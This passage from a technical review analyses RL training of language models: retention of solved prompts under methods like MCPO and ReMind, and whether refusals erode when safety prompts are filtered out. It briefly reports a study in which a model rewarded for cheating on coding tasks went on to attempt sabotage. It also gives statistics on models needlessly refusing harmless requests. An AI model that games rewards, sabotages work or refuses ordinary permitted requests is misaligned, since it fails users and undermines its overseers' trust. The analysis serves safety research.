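| Tilted toward 1, with an average of 90% (Beta(9,1)) | 96.2% | 1.2 points |
| Bunched at both ends (Beta(½,½)) | 97.1% | 2.1 points |
| Half the prompts at 100%, half at 80% | 99.5% | 4.5 points |

Liao and colleagues found that most prompts in their run had either very low or very high accuracy, so the third pool may be the closest match. If so, a real drop of about two points is plausible. But this estimate depends heavily on the exact distribution of pass rates near 1. If every prompt had a pass rate of 95%, the second score would be 95% even without drift.

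The missing control is a second sample of responses from the model before the update. The resampling effect would not contribute to any difference between that sample and the one taken after the update, because neither would have influenced which prompts were chosen. With 16 responses per prompt, the researchers could select prompts using the first eight and use the other eight as the baseline, without generating any more.

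A repeated measurement of this kind shows how much scores vary by chance. To check the initial estimates for ThinkPrior, Sha and colleagues had an unchanged model answer 250 mathematics prompts 16 times each, on two occasions. Only 119 prompts got the same score both times, but the average score moved by just 1.4 percentage points because rises and falls mostly canceled. If they had kept only the prompts with perfect scores the first time, the average could only have stayed the same or fallen, because no score could have risen.

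### The penalty in MCPO

To hold mastered prompts in place, Liao and colleagues add a penalty called hinge-KL, which applies only to those prompts. Let d be the change in the log-probability of a token over the latest update. The penalty for that token is

- 0, if d is between −δ and δ
- e^d − d − 1 − c, otherwise

The constant c is the value of e^d − d − 1 at whichever limit d has crossed, so the penalty starts from zero there. The method, MCPO, averages the penalty over the tokens of each response and over the mastered prompts, then subtracts it from the training objective with a weight of 1. MCPO uses δ = 0.01, which allows each token's probability to change by about 1% per update without penalty.

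Hinge-KL compares the model with its own state before the latest update, whereas the usual KL term in GRPO compares it with a fixed reference. Hinge-KL therefore limits sudden changes but permits slow ones. If a token's log-probability fell by 0.009 at every update, the penalty would always be zero, but after 100 updates the token's probability would be 59% lower.

MCPO also gives more weight than GRPO to prompts that the model gets mostly right. In GRPO, a prompt's weight falls as its pass rate rises above 0.5. MCPO keeps the weight at 0.5, so a group with 15 correct responses out of 16 gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.24.

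Liao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are average accuracy over eight responses per problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% | 51.7% |
| New weights only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% | 52.1% |
| Hinge-KL only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% | 54.7% |
| Both (MCPO) | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% | 54.8% |

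Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the penalty. With a 14-billion-parameter model, MCPO raised the average from 60.9% to 63.2%. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts also rose in five of six comparisons, so the penalty did not seem to limit the model's range of solutions. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to 11 more correct responses out of 240.

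It is less clear that the penalty works by preserving accuracy on solved prompts. Accuracy on mastered prompts was higher and steadier under MCPO than under DAPO, though it still dipped one step later. But MCPO also had more mastered prompts at a time, so their underlying accuracies may have been more concentrated near 1, which alone would shrink the resampling effect.

MCPO also reduced the share of prompts that the model always failed, which Liao and colleagues did not expect. The variety of the model's responses stayed moderate under MCPO but grew sharply under DAPO. Both findings suggest the hinge-KL penalty may stabilize training in general, rather than only protect solved prompts. Applying it to randomly chosen prompts would help to separate these explanations. Like RL-ZVP, hinge-KL needs fresh responses, so it can't protect prompts that a predictive filter skips.

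### A queue for reviewing solved prompts

Qin and colleagues studied retention over longer periods. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles both images and text, on 123,000 difficult reasoning problems, with 256 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They define retention as

|M_t ∩ M_{t+Δ}| / |M_t|

M_t is the set of prompts that the model has mastered at step t. The formula gives the share of these prompts that the model has also mastered Δ steps later.

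The run lasted about 450 steps, slightly less than one pass through the data, so ordinary GRPO never reused a prompt. In this respect it resembles a filter that permanently drops every prompt after its first perfect score. But GRPO kept drawing new problems at random, including easy ones, many of which a difficulty filter would remove.

Their method, ReMind, returns to some of the solved prompts:

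- When a new prompt gets eight correct responses out of eight, it enters a review queue with a probability of 25%.
- Every fifth step, 25 of the 256 prompts in the batch come from the front of the queue. The model writes new responses to them, and training proceeds as usual.
- A reviewed prompt leaves the queue if all eight responses are correct. Otherwise it goes to the back of the queue for another review.

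The reviews replace new prompts, so the number of rollouts per step stays the same. Reviews make up about 2% of the training prompts and add about 3% to the running time.

In one log of 1,275 reviews, 269 (21%) had both correct and incorrect responses. Qin and colleagues describe these as partial regressions. But every prompt in the queue had been chosen for a perfect score, so the resampling effect applies here too. After eight correct responses out of eight, a uniform prior gives a 9/17 chance that the next eight will also be correct. Almost all of the remaining 47% would be mixed groups, even without any drift. If pass rates were instead clustered near 0 and 1, about 29% would still be mixed. The 21% figure by itself is therefore not evidence of regression. The count also includes repeat reviews, which cover prompts that had already failed one.

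A second log covers 79 rounds of review. The share of prompts that kept their perfect score was 72% in reviews between steps 50 and 150, and 82% in reviews between steps 300 and 440. The increase could mean that the model was retaining more, or only that more of the solved prompts had pass rates close to 1 by then.

### Comparisons that allow for luck

The delayed-review experiment is stronger evidence. Qin and colleagues trained two copies of the model from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts in both, immediately in one and after a delay in the other. They measured retention by how many prompts still got 16 correct responses out of 16. Luck in the original selection affects both copies equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. With a 20-step delay, the delayed copy had lower retention for most of the waiting period and improved once review began. The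 gap between the copies widened as the delay increased from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 steps.

This is good evidence that review helps, but the gap may overstate how much is lost without it. Some of the mastered prompts will have had pass rates of about 0.9, and the corrections from reviewing them can raise those rates further. A gap could therefore open even if the copy without review got no worse.

Qin and colleagues also measured correct-set loss, the number of validation problems that the model had solved at an earlier check but got wrong at the current one. It reached about 190 with GRPO and about 155 with ReMind. Chance raises both counts considerably. If each check uses one response, a problem with a constant 30% pass rate would count as lost at the tenth check about two-thirds of the time.

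The difference of 35 is more informative because both models faced the same checks. However, each model had solved about 500 problems at some point, and each of those is either currently right or lost. Having 35 fewer lost problems therefore means having 35 more right, or about 5% of the 700 validation problems. Correct-set loss reflects the same gain as accuracy, so it isn't independent evidence that better retention caused that gain.

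A third comparison followed prompts after they had passed review and left the queue. Of the prompts that had left by step 200, 11.5% got at least one wrong response out of 16 at a later checkpoint, compared with 15.3% when the GRPO model answered the same prompts at the same step. For prompts that had left by step 260, the figures were 12.3% and 16.4%. If every prompt had the same pass rate, 11.5% and 15.3% would correspond to pass rates of about 99.2% and 99.0% per response, so the two models are almost equally reliable on these prompts.

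This comparison also favors ReMind, because it uses prompts on which the ReMind model had scored perfectly, whether or not the GRPO model had. Some of the 15.3% may be prompts that the GRPO model never mastered. A fairer test would use only prompts that both models had mastered at the time.

### Gains from review

On eight image-and-text benchmarks, ReMind raised average accuracy from 60.25% to 64.06% when added to GRPO, and from 61.02% to 64.46% when added to DAPO. The gain was smaller, from 63.42% to 64.96%, when it was added to VCRL, a curriculum that favors prompts with varied rewards. On six video benchmarks, ReMind beat GRPO by 3.2 points.

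More review was not always better, and the choice of prompts had an unexpected effect:

| Training | Share of prompts used for review | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 60.25% |
| GRPO with random prompts seen before | about 2% | 62.92% |
| GRPO with random prompts mastered before | about 2% | 62.40% |
| ReMind | about 1% | 62.98% |
| ReMind | about 2% | 64.06% |
| ReMind | about 4% | 63.19% |
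| ReMind | about 10% | 62.83% |

Qin and colleagues suggest that larger budgets brought no further gain because they displaced too many new prompts. Reviewing only solved prompts scored half a point lower than reviewing random prompts the model had seen. This weakens their explanation that the benefit came from protecting solved prompts, since reviewing only those should then have worked at least as well. The random selection probably did better because it includes problems the model still gets partly wrong, which more often produce a correction.

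ReMind's advantage over both random strategies may have a similar cause, because its queue gives repeated practice on prompts that have failed a review. Returning prompts to the queue after they had passed brought no benefit, with that version averaging 63.78%.

Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the gain either. When Qin and colleagues trained with GRPO for a second full pass through the data, validation accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 53.9% for a single pass with ReMind. But the gain is surprisingly large for so few corrections. In the 79 logged rounds, 434 reviews included a failure, out of roughly 115,000 rollout groups in the whole run, so less than 0.4% of the groups would have to account for a gain of almost four points.

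The GRPO baseline might also have been unusually weak. Qin and colleagues repeated ReMind with three more random seeds, and the averages were almost identical, at 64.18% with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. They did not repeat the GRPO run, so its variation is unknown. GRPO scored 56.6% on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, while six of the seven other methods they compared without ReMind scored above 62%. The comparisons with GRPO all rely on this one run, so if it scored low by chance, they all overstate the benefit of review.

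### Why other papers find that solved prompts stay solved

Studies that report stability have almost the same numbers as those that report regression. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for three epochs. In the third epoch, the model again fully solved 81.2% of the prompts it had fully solved in the second. The paper concludes that solved prompts rarely revert and that removing them permanently is justified. In ReMind's log, 79% of reviews were perfect again, and Qin and colleagues treated the rest as evidence of regression. Liu and colleagues found similar retention rates in their tool-calling experiments. Without a control for resampling, we can't tell from any of these numbers how much the model had changed.

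*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* also tested permanent removal, in a method called Pilot-Commit. The method samples a few responses to each candidate prompt, then uses the rest of its budget on prompts whose responses vary usefully. If all the initial responses are correct, it removes the prompt permanently. Removal cut responses per step by 23%, and the model's best average accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 46.9% without removal. In a separate test on other training data, a looser rule that removed about 35% of the prompts gave similar accuracy to a strict one that removed about 22%.

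*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends a recipe, ScaleRL, that also permanently removes any prompt whose recorded pass rate reaches 0.9. These results show that removing solved prompts doesn't necessarily lower average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. But those benchmarks don't include the removed prompts, so they don't measure whether the model got worse at them.

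Some papers report much more forgetting. *RLoop* (2025) compared pairs of checkpoints from one run, with 32 responses per validation question. The share of problems solvable at one checkpoint but not at the other often exceeded 10% and reached 35%. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared eight checkpoints per model and found that, on average, models answered up to 25% of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. Answers often switched back and forth between right and wrong. Answers to questions near the limit of a model's ability can switch this way without any lasting loss, and the model may never have mastered those questions.

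A control can show that some losses are real. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles with PPO and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 test puzzles at several checkpoints. They counted a puzzle as solved if any response was correct. The model solved 91 puzzles at step 50, but only 58 of those (64%) at step 275. Zhou and Li then sampled up to 2,048 responses to each of the 33 lost puzzles, and none were correct. The same model solved all 33 comparison puzzles, chosen from those it could still do, within 64 samples, and that difference is too large to be explained by bad luck.

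The model had never come close to mastering the lost puzzles, however. At step 50, only 2.7% of its responses to them were correct, compared with 11.7% for the 58 puzzles it kept. By step 275, it no longer gave a validly formatted answer to any of the lost puzzles, so formatting failures account for an unknown part of the loss. Its accuracy on the kept puzzles rose to 73.7%.

Data from Qin and colleagues link these findings. They sampled 64 responses to each of their 700 validation problems before training, after GRPO and after ReMind. The table shows four of their seven difficulty groups. A problem counts as worse if its accuracy was lower after training than before.

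| Accuracy before training | Problems | Average before | After GRPO | After ReMind | Worse after GRPO | Worse after ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0%, up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| 30% to 50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| 50% to 70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| 90% to 100% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

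Review helped mainly with problems that the model could solve only some of the time. On problems it already solved reliably, ordinary GRPO lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The drop was this small even though the training data contained only problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. This pattern fits the mathematical limit on how far one update can move a pass rate that is already close to 1. It also explains how permanent removal can be harmless on average even when the model gets worse at some problems it previously solved.

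All of these experiments used mathematics, puzzles, tool calls or visual reasoning, and none tested refusals. The mastered validation problems also resembled the training problems, so training on the latter could have helped maintain performance on the former. A request for a phishing email has much less in common with algebra problems. If the percentages were refusal rates on harmful requests, a fall from 98.1% to 97.8% would mean that the model complied with 2.2% of the requests instead of 1.9%, an increase of about one-sixth.

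## Do safety behaviors weaken when training leaves them out?

Many reinforcement learning runs use only mathematics, code or factual questions, with no safety prompts. The starting model often refuses most harmful requests already, so these runs show what happens to refusals when training leaves out safety prompts. They are the most extreme case of predictive filtering, in which the filter skips every safety prompt from the first step.

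A filter that keeps some safety prompts should usually do less damage, unless it upsets the balance between harmful and harmless requests.

The best of these studies test a model on the same harmful requests before and after training, and don't choose requests because the model scored perfectly on them the first time. This means the resampling effect can't explain a rise in harmful responses. The results still conflict, partly because the studies used different training methods and tasks, and their tests measured different things.

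### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

The main evidence that little is lost comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave 1,418 harmful requests from five collections to Qwen2.5 models before and after training. Six of the trained models had learned mathematics or coding through RLVR, and two had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning. One automated judge scored the harm in each response from 0 to 4, and another classified it as harmful or not.

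On average, RLVR lowered the harm score by 0.019, too little to distinguish from zero, and the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.83 and the share by about 25 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining safety.

The table averages the harmful-response rates across the five collections, weighted by the number of requests in each. The rates differ widely between starting models, which these averages don't show.

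| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
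| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Both large drops come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which responded harmfully to 60% of the requests before training and so had relatively little safe behavior to lose. The harmful-response rate rose in the other four RLVR comparisons. The largest rise, 4 points, was in the model that was safest before training. It came almost entirely from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful prompts, where the rate went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

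The results therefore support a weaker claim than Cho and colleagues make. In models that already refused most harmful requests, RLVR without safety prompts increased harmful responses slightly, while supervised fine-tuning increased them greatly. The two supervised models came from other research groups and used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Cho and colleagues also stopped their own RLVR runs early and kept a small KL penalty, which many recipes for training reasoning models leave out.

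They also offer a mathematical argument. Under the KL-regularized objective, the ideal model multiplies the probability of each kind of response by w = exp(g/β), where g is the chance that the response earns the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If s is the chance that the response is safe, then for each prompt

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. A mathematics reward doesn't distinguish between possible responses to a phishing request, so w is constant, the covariance is zero and the predicted change in safety is zero.

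This prediction assumes that the model can adjust its responses to each prompt separately, so it leaves out interference between prompts. Cho and colleagues derive a worst-case bound for prompts where safety and reward are related, but it can be very loose. If β is close to zero, the bound allows safety to change by 33 percentage points when 90% of the responses to a prompt earn the reward, and by 100 points, the largest possible change, when half of them do.

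*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a more general reason why reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting. It reports that models forget more the further their responses to the new task move from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. In on-policy training, the model learns from responses it has just generated, so it tends to find a solution to the new task that is close to its existing behavior. Many solutions are possible, and supervised training can lead to one much further from that behavior.

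*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea of distance more precise. Suppose a pass-or-fail check accepts a share α of a model's responses to a prompt. Of all the distributions that contain only accepted responses, the closest to the original model is the model's own output with the rejected responses removed. Its KL divergence from the original is −ln α, or 0.69 when half the responses pass. Another model's accepted responses are farther from the original if their distribution differs from that of the original model's accepted responses.

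When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety responses written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The experiment measured damage to reasoning from safety data, which is the reverse of the usual concern, but it supports the view that training on another model's writing can disrupt existing abilities.

However, both accounts refer to distance measured on the training prompts. A model can stay close to its starting behavior on algebra and still change how it responds to a phishing request. Learning from its own responses makes such a change less likely but doesn't prevent it.

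### Refusals that are easy to overwrite

The form of a refusal may also affect how well it survives later training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues propose that stock refusals are "outlier modes", narrow responses that have little connection to the request or to the model's usual language. Such responses would be easy to learn, because one sentence fits every harmful request, but also easy for later training to overwrite.

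In the first experiment, two instruction-tuned models answered 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of responses to harmless instructions, but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with the same few words.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models to respond to harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural response that explained the problem with the specific request. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on new harmful prompts. They matched the natural responses much less closely. Part of this gap comes from measuring word overlap with the target, since one repeated sentence is easier to match than a different response for each prompt.

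The gradients showed a similar pattern. On four harmful prompts, the gradient size was 59 for the fixed refusal, 54 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7 for natural responses. By this measure, the fixed refusal was about as unfamiliar to the model as the arbitrary sentence. But Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length, relevance and familiarity.

Zhang and colleagues tested retention by fine-tuning three base models in two stages, first on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on 10,000 harmless instructions alone. After each stage, they measured the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The last column of the table gives the net loss of safe responses as a share of the number after the first stage.

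| Model | Training response to harmful requests | Harmful after stage 1 | Harmful after stage 2 | Safe responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| | Ordinary model responses | 46.5% | 63.8% | 32% |
| | Natural responses | 28.8% | 58.7% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 82% |
| | Ordinary model responses | 18.3% | 73.2% | 67% |
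| | Natural responses | 10.5% | 70.1% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 65% |
| | Ordinary model responses | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| | Natural responses | 35.1% | 60.6% | 39% |

For all three models, natural responses gave the lowest harmful rate at both stages and lost a smaller share of safe responses than fixed refusals did. The evidence that natural responses are the most durable is weaker. On Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 30 points with natural responses, compared with 26 for fixed refusals and 17 for the ordinary responses of an instruction-tuned model. Much of the benefit on Qwen came from the model learning safety better initially.

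Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the starting model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, could predict later losses. Perplexity's correlation with the rise in harm was 0.49 to 0.67 within each model's experiments but only 0.28 across all the experiments, so familiar wording is at most part of the explanation.

The losses were large even when the model had almost never responded harmfully before. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model on pairs of safer and less safe responses, which reduced its rate of harmful responses on AdvBench to 0.06%. After supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the rate rose to 75.4%. Before that fine-tuning, a predictive filter would have treated almost all of the AdvBench requests as mastered.

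This shows that a perfect record of refusing does not guarantee that the refusals will last. But all the later training in these experiments was supervised, so they did not test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics would overwrite the same refusals. Cho and colleagues found much smaller losses, which suggests that it would overwrite them more slowly, if at all.

### Refusals in conversation and in tool use

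Reinforcement learning can weaken safety behaviors more when the new task rewards something that conflicts with refusing. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. The training data contained only ordinary questions, and the models earned rewards for correct answers in the required format.

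The models seemed unchanged on a direct test of refusals. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen scored about 92 and Llama scored above 96, both before and after training. Like their starting models, the trained models often replaced a harmful request with a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime.

Yang and colleagues also scored the safety of each search query. In adversarial tests aimed at the search tool, the trained models' queries scored up to 68.6% lower than those of their starting models for Qwen, and up to 69.6% lower for Llama. The trained models were also more likely to continue making harmful searches. GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO did.

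They attribute this to the reward. Queries that closely match the question tend to find the right answer, so training favors them, even though the starting model had learned to reword harmful requests. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose while search safety in the adversarial tests fell. Training on algebra creates this conflict less directly, which may help explain why Cho and colleagues found smaller losses. The search agents became less safe even though their training objective included a KL penalty.

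Yang and colleagues reversed the damage without including safety prompts in the training data. They identified a direction in the model's internal activations associated with harmful searches, then penalized queries that moved in that direction. This restored search safety to its starting level within 200 steps, without reducing accuracy on the questions. They needed a separate set of 600 harmful instructions to find the direction, but did not train the model on them.

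*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar difference between conversation and tool use. A model learned to cheat on coding tasks, earning the reward without doing the intended work, and then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which the model acts through tools. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

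The original cause there was cheating, not missing safety prompts, but the result is still evidence about coverage because good behavior learned in conversation did not carry over to another setting. Missing data left a similar gap in Claude Opus 4, on requests where the harmful instructions came from a system prompt. If a filter kept conversational refusals and dropped the tool-use ones, a chat benchmark could miss the loss.

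### Released models and the limits of before-and-after tests

Many claims that reasoning training harms safety are based on comparisons between released models. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.91. On requests for harmful information, they scored 0.37 and 0.90.

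However, DeepSeek built its 7B reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the second model in this comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses to 60% of the requests in Cho and colleagues' tests, so some of the gap probably existed before DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek also used supervised training on text written by the larger R1 model, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

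Lee and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that reasoning-oriented training can weaken safety. They also find that many released models are unsafe. The same DeepSeek model gives harmful responses to 57.0% of HarmBench requests, and Qwen3-8B does so for 35.1%. But they don't test either model before its reasoning training, so their figures can't show how much safety that training removed.

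Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested 12 versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. One branch of training produced an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and the other a reasoning model (Think). The table gives the share of final answers that a judge considered unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

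| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after all training | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after all training | 7.6% | 15.3% |

An earlier checkpoint in the Instruct branch was safer than the final one. Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both branches also trained on preferences between pairs of responses, which raised the unsafe rate. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench. The final figures therefore don't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Latif and colleagues also warn that the two branches differ in their data and objectives.

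Other checkpoints were trained with reinforcement learning but without the earlier assistant training. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 35.1% after training on mathematics, 25.7% after code, 10.3% after instruction following and 55.7% after a general set of tasks. On AILuminate, the rate after mathematics training was 39.2%, slightly above the base model's 35.4%. The unsafe rate varied with the training task, but the base model was already unsafe and had fewer safe responses to lose.

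The way a model produces its answer can also look like a loss of safety. Qwen3 models can respond directly or reason at length first, using the same parameters. Latif and colleagues tested both modes:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the 8B model could be due to chance, but the smaller models were significantly less safe when they reasoned. The models were not trained between the two tests, so forgetting can't explain any of this difference. If training teaches a model to reason at length, a comparison of its safety before and after training therefore combines any loss of learned refusals with the effect of reasoning itself.

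Unfinished responses can also distort the measured rate of unsafe answers. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model hadn't refused those requests. In a separate test with eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests, unsafe answers rose from 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B to 16.6% for VibeThinker. This test compares a model with the one it was built from, but VibeThinker's developers combined several training techniques, so the cause of the increase remains unclear.

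### Needless refusal of harmless requests

Leaving out harmless requests can also make a model refuse too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to harmless wording in harmful training prompts. A model that learns to refuse a request to create a fake testimonial video may also associate refusal with creating videos or with the phrase "Can you help me".

Xue and colleagues removed the harmful intent from training prompts and kept the rest of the wording. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After supervised safety training that included general harmless data, it refused 71.4%. When the researchers rewrote the harmless versions to be much less similar to the original prompts, the trained model refused 45.4%. The closer a harmless request was to the harmful training data, the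 more likely the model was to refuse it.

They then trained on these harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. The next table compares this matched data with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, in reinforcement learning on the same Llama model. Both runs also trained on harmful requests and rewarded harmless responses to them.

| Test | Before training | With general harmless data | With matched harmless data |
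|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| Hard harmless OR-Bench requests refused | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Everyday Koala requests refused | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Harmful HEx-PHI requests answered | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

Before training, the model answered 90% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. After reinforcement learning on the general data, it answered only 33%. It still answered nearly all the everyday requests, so a general test of helpfulness would not have shown the drop.

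A predictive filter could create a similar mixture by skipping the alarming-sounding but harmless requests that the model already answers. Kim and colleagues' results show that the proportion of harmless prompts matters, and Xue and colleagues' show that the type matters too. This may also be relevant to the fall in Beam's compliance during reinforcement learning.

But the model answered three times as many harmful SORRY-Bench requests with the matched data as with the general data. Some of these figures may be inaccurate, because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method could mistake a helpful answer that begins with an apology for a refusal, or miss a refusal in unusual words.

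Refusals spread further with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training with the general data led the model to refuse 95.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, none of which it had refused before. After reinforcement learning on the same types of data, it still refused none. With reinforcement learning, refusals spread to harmless requests that resembled the harmful prompts, but not to requests very different from them.

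### The closest test of a prompt filter

Lee and colleagues selected safety prompts that the model already handled reliably. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the original model and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handled safely 98% of the time had a 90% chance of being kept, compared with 3% for one that it handled safely half the time. They then fine-tuned the model on one safe response to each remaining prompt.

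This selection is nearly the opposite of what a predictive filter does, and it did not make Qwen3-8B safer. The model's average failure rate, which combines harmful responses with needless refusals, was 19.6% before training and 21.3% after. When Lee and colleagues instead told the original model to refuse harmful prompts as it wrote the training responses, the data also covered requests it would otherwise have answered. Fine-tuning on that data lowered the failure rate to 4.5%.

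The result gives some support to predictive filtering, since prompts that a model already handles safely may teach it little, even in supervised training. But the model was not learning mathematics or another new task at the same time, so there was little to weaken its refusals. The experiment therefore can't show whether keeping those prompts would help preserve refusals while a model learns something new.

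If refusals do weaken, adding safety prompts later may not be enough to restore them. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B using GRPO with 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and its rate of unsafe responses fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%. Another method, which tries random changes to the parameters and moves toward those that score best, lowered the rate to 9.9% with only 30 prompts. The two runs used different data and budgets, so the difference may not be due to the training method. Lee and colleagues had more success using GRPO for safety training, which reduced Qwen3-0.6B's average failure rate from 48.2% to 37.0%.

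None of these studies applied a predictive filter to a pool of safety and reasoning prompts and measured safety by category. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same pool, one with the filter and one without, for the same number of updates. It would then compare the two models' refusals and their answers to harmless requests in each category, in both conversation and tool use.

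## How an outdated predictor narrows the training set

The runs that weakened refusals excluded safety prompts from the start. A predictive filter can gradually exclude them too, because it stops measuring the prompts it skips. If the model later gets worse at a skipped prompt, the filter has no new result that would bring the prompt back.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the model refuses the phishing request in all 16 responses in a group. The filter predicts another group of all refusals and skips the prompt. Training on other prompts then changes the model, and its refusal rate on the phishing prompt falls to 0.6. The filter's record still shows 16 refusals out of 16, so it keeps skipping the prompt. A new group of 16 would almost certainly contain both refusals and compliant responses, which would make the prompt one of the most useful in the pool.

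If the filter makes the opposite mistake and expects mixed rewards from a solved prompt, the model generates 16 responses, all of them refuse, and the estimate rises. This wastes 16 rollouts but corrects the error. When the filter wrongly skips a prompt, the model generates no responses that could reveal the error, so most of the mistakes that last are of this kind.

The loop can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Qu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between MoPPS's predictions and the observed pass rates on the prompts in each training batch. The 90% figure for DPS is the share of selected prompts that gave mixed rewards, so neither measurement includes useful prompts that the filter skipped.

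Mao and colleagues recognize this risk and call it a "negative feedback loop". They tested DPS on the 256 least-sampled prompts and found only a small loss of accuracy. This test is more informative because it generated new responses to prompts that DPS had rarely selected. But overall accuracy can be high even when DPS makes the errors that matter here, which are missed changes in difficulty. If 250 of the 256 prompts were still as easy or as hard as DPS predicted, and it missed the change in the other six, its accuracy would still be about 98%.

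### How an estimate ages

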